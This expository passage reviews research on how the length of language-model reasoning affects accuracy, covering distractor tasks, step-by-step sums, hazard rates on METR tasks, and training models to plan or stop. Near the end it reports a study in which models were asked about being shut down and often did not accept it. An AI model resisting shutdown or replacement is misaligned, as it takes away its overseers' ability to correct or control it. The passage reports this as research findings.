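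Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks in which more of this reasoning leads to worse answers. In the simplest task, the prompt states that you have an apple and an orange, adds one to five irrelevant mathematical statements, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85 to 90 percent when it reasoned at length. When the researchers inserted irrelevant Python code instead, its accuracy fell to about 80 percent.

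The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the first, they asked the model to use a small or large number of tokens. In the second, they set no budget, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. They then compared the shortest answers to all the questions with the second shortest, and so on.

Ranking each question's answers by length controls for differences in difficulty between questions, because every question contributes one answer to each rank. It still can't show that length causes mistakes. Suppose that in half its attempts at a question, a model finds a solution quickly, writes 1,000 tokens and is right 90 percent of the time. In the other half it gets stuck, writes 5,000 tokens and is right 40 percent of the time. The short answers are more accurate, but if stopping every attempt at 1,000 tokens reduced the accuracy of the stuck attempts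 to 20 percent, overall accuracy would fall from 65 to 55 percent.

Setting a budget avoids this problem because the experimenter picks the budget before the model starts. But asking the model to keep to a budget also changes the prompt, and the models followed the budgets only loosely. The evidence is most convincing where both methods agree.

| Task and model | Accuracy with larger budgets | Accuracy of longer answers to the same question |
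|---|---|---|
| Counting with irrelevant mathematics, Claude Opus 4 | Falls | Falls |
| Counting with irrelevant mathematics, DeepSeek R1 | No such fall | Falls from 70 to 30 percent with five distractors |
| Counting with irrelevant code, Claude Opus 4 | Falls | Falls less |
| Counting with irrelevant code, OpenAI o3 | Rises | Rises with one distractor, unclear with more |
| Logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 | Rises, falls, then recovers | Falls |
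| Logic puzzles, OpenAI o3 | Mostly unclear | Falls |

Extra reasoning very probably caused Claude Opus 4 to make mistakes on the counting questions. R1's 40-point drop is the most dramatic result but weaker evidence, because it appeared only when the researchers ranked the answers. R1 may have written more on attempts that had already gone wrong.

The same doubt applies to the logic puzzles. Gema and colleagues found that the shortest answers worked through the clues systematically, while the longest often tried every arrangement and revisited deductions that were already sound. They suggest that a fixed budget may discourage this aimless searching. But a model that is already failing to solve a puzzle will also write more, so the searching could be a result of the failure as well as a cause of it.

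Some of the models' errors came from mistaking an easy question for a famous puzzle it resembled. The researchers wrote trivial questions in the style of such puzzles, including one that gives the odds of a shared birthday "in a room" of people and then asks how many rooms there are. Claude Opus 4 and R1 again did worse with larger budgets, and they often began their reasoning by naming the puzzle and applying its complicated solution. When the researchers set the budget, o3 did better as they added distractors, apparently because the extra text made the puzzle harder to recognise.

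In another task, which resembles the jam experiment, the models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades less well. Adding examples of 8 or 16 other students, with their grades, to the prompt largely corrected this. Like Hansen and Zilberstein's records of past runs, these examples gave the model something outside its own reasoning to check its estimates against.

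Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high with longer reasoning. Gema and colleagues built their tasks to find failures, so the results don't show how often longer reasoning lowers accuracy in ordinary use. The models date from the first half of 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with newer ones that may fail less often or on different questions.

Training can change how the length of a model's reasoning affects its accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound. Before training, its accuracy fell sharply when it reasoned for longer. After the researchers rewarded it for the quality of its reasoning as well as for its answers, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5 percent. When they also penalised unnecessary reasoning, accuracy peaked at 77.1 percent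 with only about 35 to 40 tokens.

### Carrying out a plan step by step

Failures on long tasks could come from bad plans or from mistakes in carrying out good ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated the second kind by giving models both the plan and all the information they needed. The prompt contained a dictionary that matched common words to numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The turns were about equally hard, so differences in difficulty could not explain why later turns went worse.

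The models first had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50 percent for 68 turns. The pⁿ calculation overestimated the models' success because p fell as the run went on.

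The researchers considered that accuracy might have fallen because the transcript grew longer, or because the model's earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. To separate these effects, they replaced the model's past answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose.

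Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning, in which the model makes new mistakes because its transcript contains old ones. This differs from the growth of errors in the simulation lemma, because the researchers checked each addition using the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not automatically make a later turn count as wrong. Self-conditioning may occur because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of errors usually continues with more.

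Larger models did much better on long transcripts. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. But they too made more mistakes when the history contained errors.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the transcript was wrong. The models did not refer to those answers in their reasoning, and the setup removed their earlier reasoning from the transcript. Deleting the history also helped models that answered directly, so part of the benefit of reasoning may come from ignoring earlier turns. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

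Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once. When reasoning, GPT-5 could add up to 2,176 numbers correctly at least 80 percent of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet up to 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 120.

These results are compatible with the failures Gema and colleagues found, because the tasks differ in how many steps they need. Adding 100 numbers takes many steps, and a model that writes the steps down has less to do at each one. Counting an apple and an orange takes almost no steps, so extra reasoning could do little except bring in the distractions.

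Long sums are a narrow test. In principle, a model could add many of the numbers in parallel, and the measure counts a run as failed after one mistake even if the model would have corrected it. But the researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including simulated household tasks and online shopping.

A later experiment, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), had a model process each new record, recognise records it had seen before and keep a count, and measured each part separately. As the run got longer, the model made more mistakes about which records were repeats, while its count stayed perfect and its handling of each record hardly changed. The mistakes increased because longer runs contained repeats from further back and because the model wrongly identified more new records as repeats. It was no worse at recognising a record from a given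 number of steps back.

Giving the model more to read had mixed results. Irrelevant text before every step made the count fail in every run. A list of the codes already seen reduced mistakes about repeats but did not eliminate them. When Serval repeated the rules before each step, which also made the transcript longer, mistakes about repeats appeared in every run within 25 steps.

### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

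Steps in real work vary in difficulty and an agent can often repair a mistake, so accuracy on sums may be a poor guide to how well a model does real work. METR, a research organisation, tests models on software and research tasks and records how long each task takes skilled people. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success.

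Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. If its time horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing Monday's work would have a 25 percent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also implies that a model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks about 0.32 times as long as its 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 minutes at 80 percent and 59 minutes at 50 percent, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

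People did not fit the formula. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20 percent of those that took 12. Ord states that a constant failure rate would predict 6.25 percent at 12 hours, but halving the success rate every 1.5 hours gives about 0.4 percent, so the gap is wider than he reported. One explanation is that people are better at recovering from early mistakes.

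Ord withdrew the constant failure rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis that replaces t/h in his formula with (t/h)ᵏ. At k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. The table shows how much k matters for agents with the same 50 percent horizon.

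| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower k means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones. This seems to help planners with long chains of steps, because an agent that gets through the early steps becomes less likely to fail.

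An agent's failure rate can seem to fall as tasks get longer even if it is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90 percent chance of success per hour of work, and half are hard, with a 10 percent chance. The agent completes 50 percent of one-hour tasks. It completes 81 percent of the easy two-hour tasks and 1 percent of the hard ones, or 41 percent overall. If every task had the same failure rate, it would complete only 25 percent of two-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall because the agent tends to fail the hard tasks early, so its later successes come almost entirely from easy ones.

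Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of the kinds that METR and Ord used, however accurately measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises during each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Repeated attempts provide the missing information. Suppose the agent tries every one-hour task twice. It succeeds both times on 81 percent of the easy tasks and 1 percent of the hard ones, or 41 percent overall, which matches its success rate on two-hour tasks. The two rates must match if the failure rate is constant within each task, because two separate hours are then as risky as two hours in a row. One two-hour attempt would be riskier than two one-hour attempts if the failure rate rose during a task, and safer if it fell.

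Zhao applied a version of this comparison to METR's records of individual attempts. No model showed a clear fall in its failure rate. In the older of two data sets, all five of the strongest models showed a clear rise, even when Zhao compared only attempts from separate batches. In the newer one, nine of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao left out tasks whose human completion times METR had estimated rather than measured.

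This work is a preprint by a single author, who reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation, coding and drafting. Its main argument against the falling rate is easy to check, as the example with easy and hard tasks shows. The evidence for a rising rate is weaker because it depends on the mix of difficulty being the same at every length and on a two-hour task being like a one-hour task continued. The data would look the same if long tasks were harder per minute. Zhao recommends testing agents on shorter and longer parts of the same real task, as the running-total experiment did with sums.

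### Training models to stop

People seem to learn roughly when thinking is worth the time, and researchers have tried to teach the same to language models. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024), the reward for a stretch of reasoning z about a question x with correct answer y is

log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ·l(z).

Here π(y | z, x) is the probability the model gives to the correct answer after reasoning, π(y | x) is the probability it gives without reasoning, l(z) is the number of reasoning tokens, and γ sets the penalty for using them. If reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the first two terms add up to about 1.39. If the rise is from 0.9 to 0.95, they add up to only 0.05, and the penalty for even brief reasoning may outweigh the gain.

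The model wrote four stretches of reasoning for each question, and the researchers kept those that received more than the average reward for that question. They retrained the original model on these and repeated the process for five rounds. Their method used 23 percent fewer tokens with a small Llama model and 32 percent fewer with a larger one than a similar method that rewards only correct answers. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 50.1 against 47.4 percent for the small model and 63.5 against 61.9 percent for the larger one, but the margins of error overlap.

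This reward resembles the value of computation, but calculating it requires the correct answer, which the model doesn't have for a new question. After training, the model relies on a learned habit instead of calculating the value of its thoughts. Such a habit ends the regress of deciding how to decide, but it may work badly on questions unlike those in training.

*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SR²AM, a language model that can search the web, read pages and run code over many turns. At each turn, a separate part of its reasoning determines whether it makes a new plan, continues the old one or acts directly. A plan lists the current situation, the proposed actions and the state the model predicts after each action.

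The model first learned from examples and then from trial and error, with rewards mainly for correct answers. During the second stage, its average planning horizon rose by 22.8 percent, while the share of turns on which it planned rose only from 84.4 to 86.4 percent. Its accuracy over 11 tests rose from 66.6 to 72.8 percent, and its reasoning grew from 4,925 to 5,414 tokens. Deng and colleagues conclude that it learned to plan further ahead rather than more often.

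After training, plans of two or more steps rose from 5.3 to 14.9 percent of turns, but the model still planned just one step on more than 70 percent of turns. The planning horizon grew most in science questions and least in web searches. That fits the theory that a planner should look less far ahead when its forecasts are unreliable, but the researchers had also limited web plans to two steps in the training examples, which partly explains the pattern.

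The system used 25.8 to 95.3 percent fewer reasoning tokens than the stronger agents of its size. One of them, MiroThinker, was more accurate (74.2 percent against 71.3) but used about twice as many tokens. It is less clear how much the decision about when to plan contributed. When the researchers removed the option to skip planning from the training examples, accuracy fell by 1.4 points and reasoning grew by about 11 percent. A model trained on the original reasoning, without added plans, was 1.3 points less accurate but used about a fifth fewer tokens.

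The benefit was clearest over a long period of training. Deng and colleagues trained a smaller version of SR²AM alongside an ordinary model built on the same base. The ordinary model's reasoning kept getting longer, but its accuracy peaked halfway through training and then fell. By the end, it reached its length limit on 22.4 percent of its attempts, so some of the decline came from answers it had not finished. The smaller SR²AM reached 56.2 percent accuracy, compared with 47.6 percent for the ordinary model, and used 34.1 percent fewer tokens. SR²AM also started with an advantage from its training examples, although a separate comparison suggested that the structure of those examples helped too. Even after training, it sometimes planned too much on simple tasks.

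### Predicting one's own answers

A model that answers without a plan in effect predicts that it can succeed without one. To test whether their models' behavior matched this prediction, De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions a model could answer correctly without reasoning from those it could not. The trained models reasoned less on the first kind, by as much as 50.3 percent for the smaller Llama model.

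A model can choose when to reason without knowing anything about itself. Reasoning helps mostly in mathematics and logic, so a model could do well by recognising mathematical questions. Deng and colleagues suggest a stricter test for SR²AM, which would compare its decisions to plan with what turned out to be necessary, and its predicted states with what happened. They leave this test for later work.

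Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues tested self-prediction in 2024. They trained language models to answer questions about what they would do in a hypothetical situation, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that it used some information the records lacked. The method worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones. This is consistent with Lloyd's proof that no shortcut works for every decision.

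Longer reasoning can also change what a model reports about itself. Gema and colleagues asked models questions such as how they would feel about being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off in 60 percent of its answers with little reasoning and in 47 percent with long reasoning. The figure for o3 rose from 72 to 76 percent, and R1's barely changed.

The researchers did not compare these answers with the models' behavior, so it is unknown whether the short or the long version predicts it more accurately. Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote that it was unsure whether its stated preference was genuine. But the shift suggests a problem for any planner that predicts its choices quickly and makes them slowly. If its choices depend on how long it reasons, a quick prediction may describe what it would choose after brief thought and be wrong about what it chooses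 after thinking longer.
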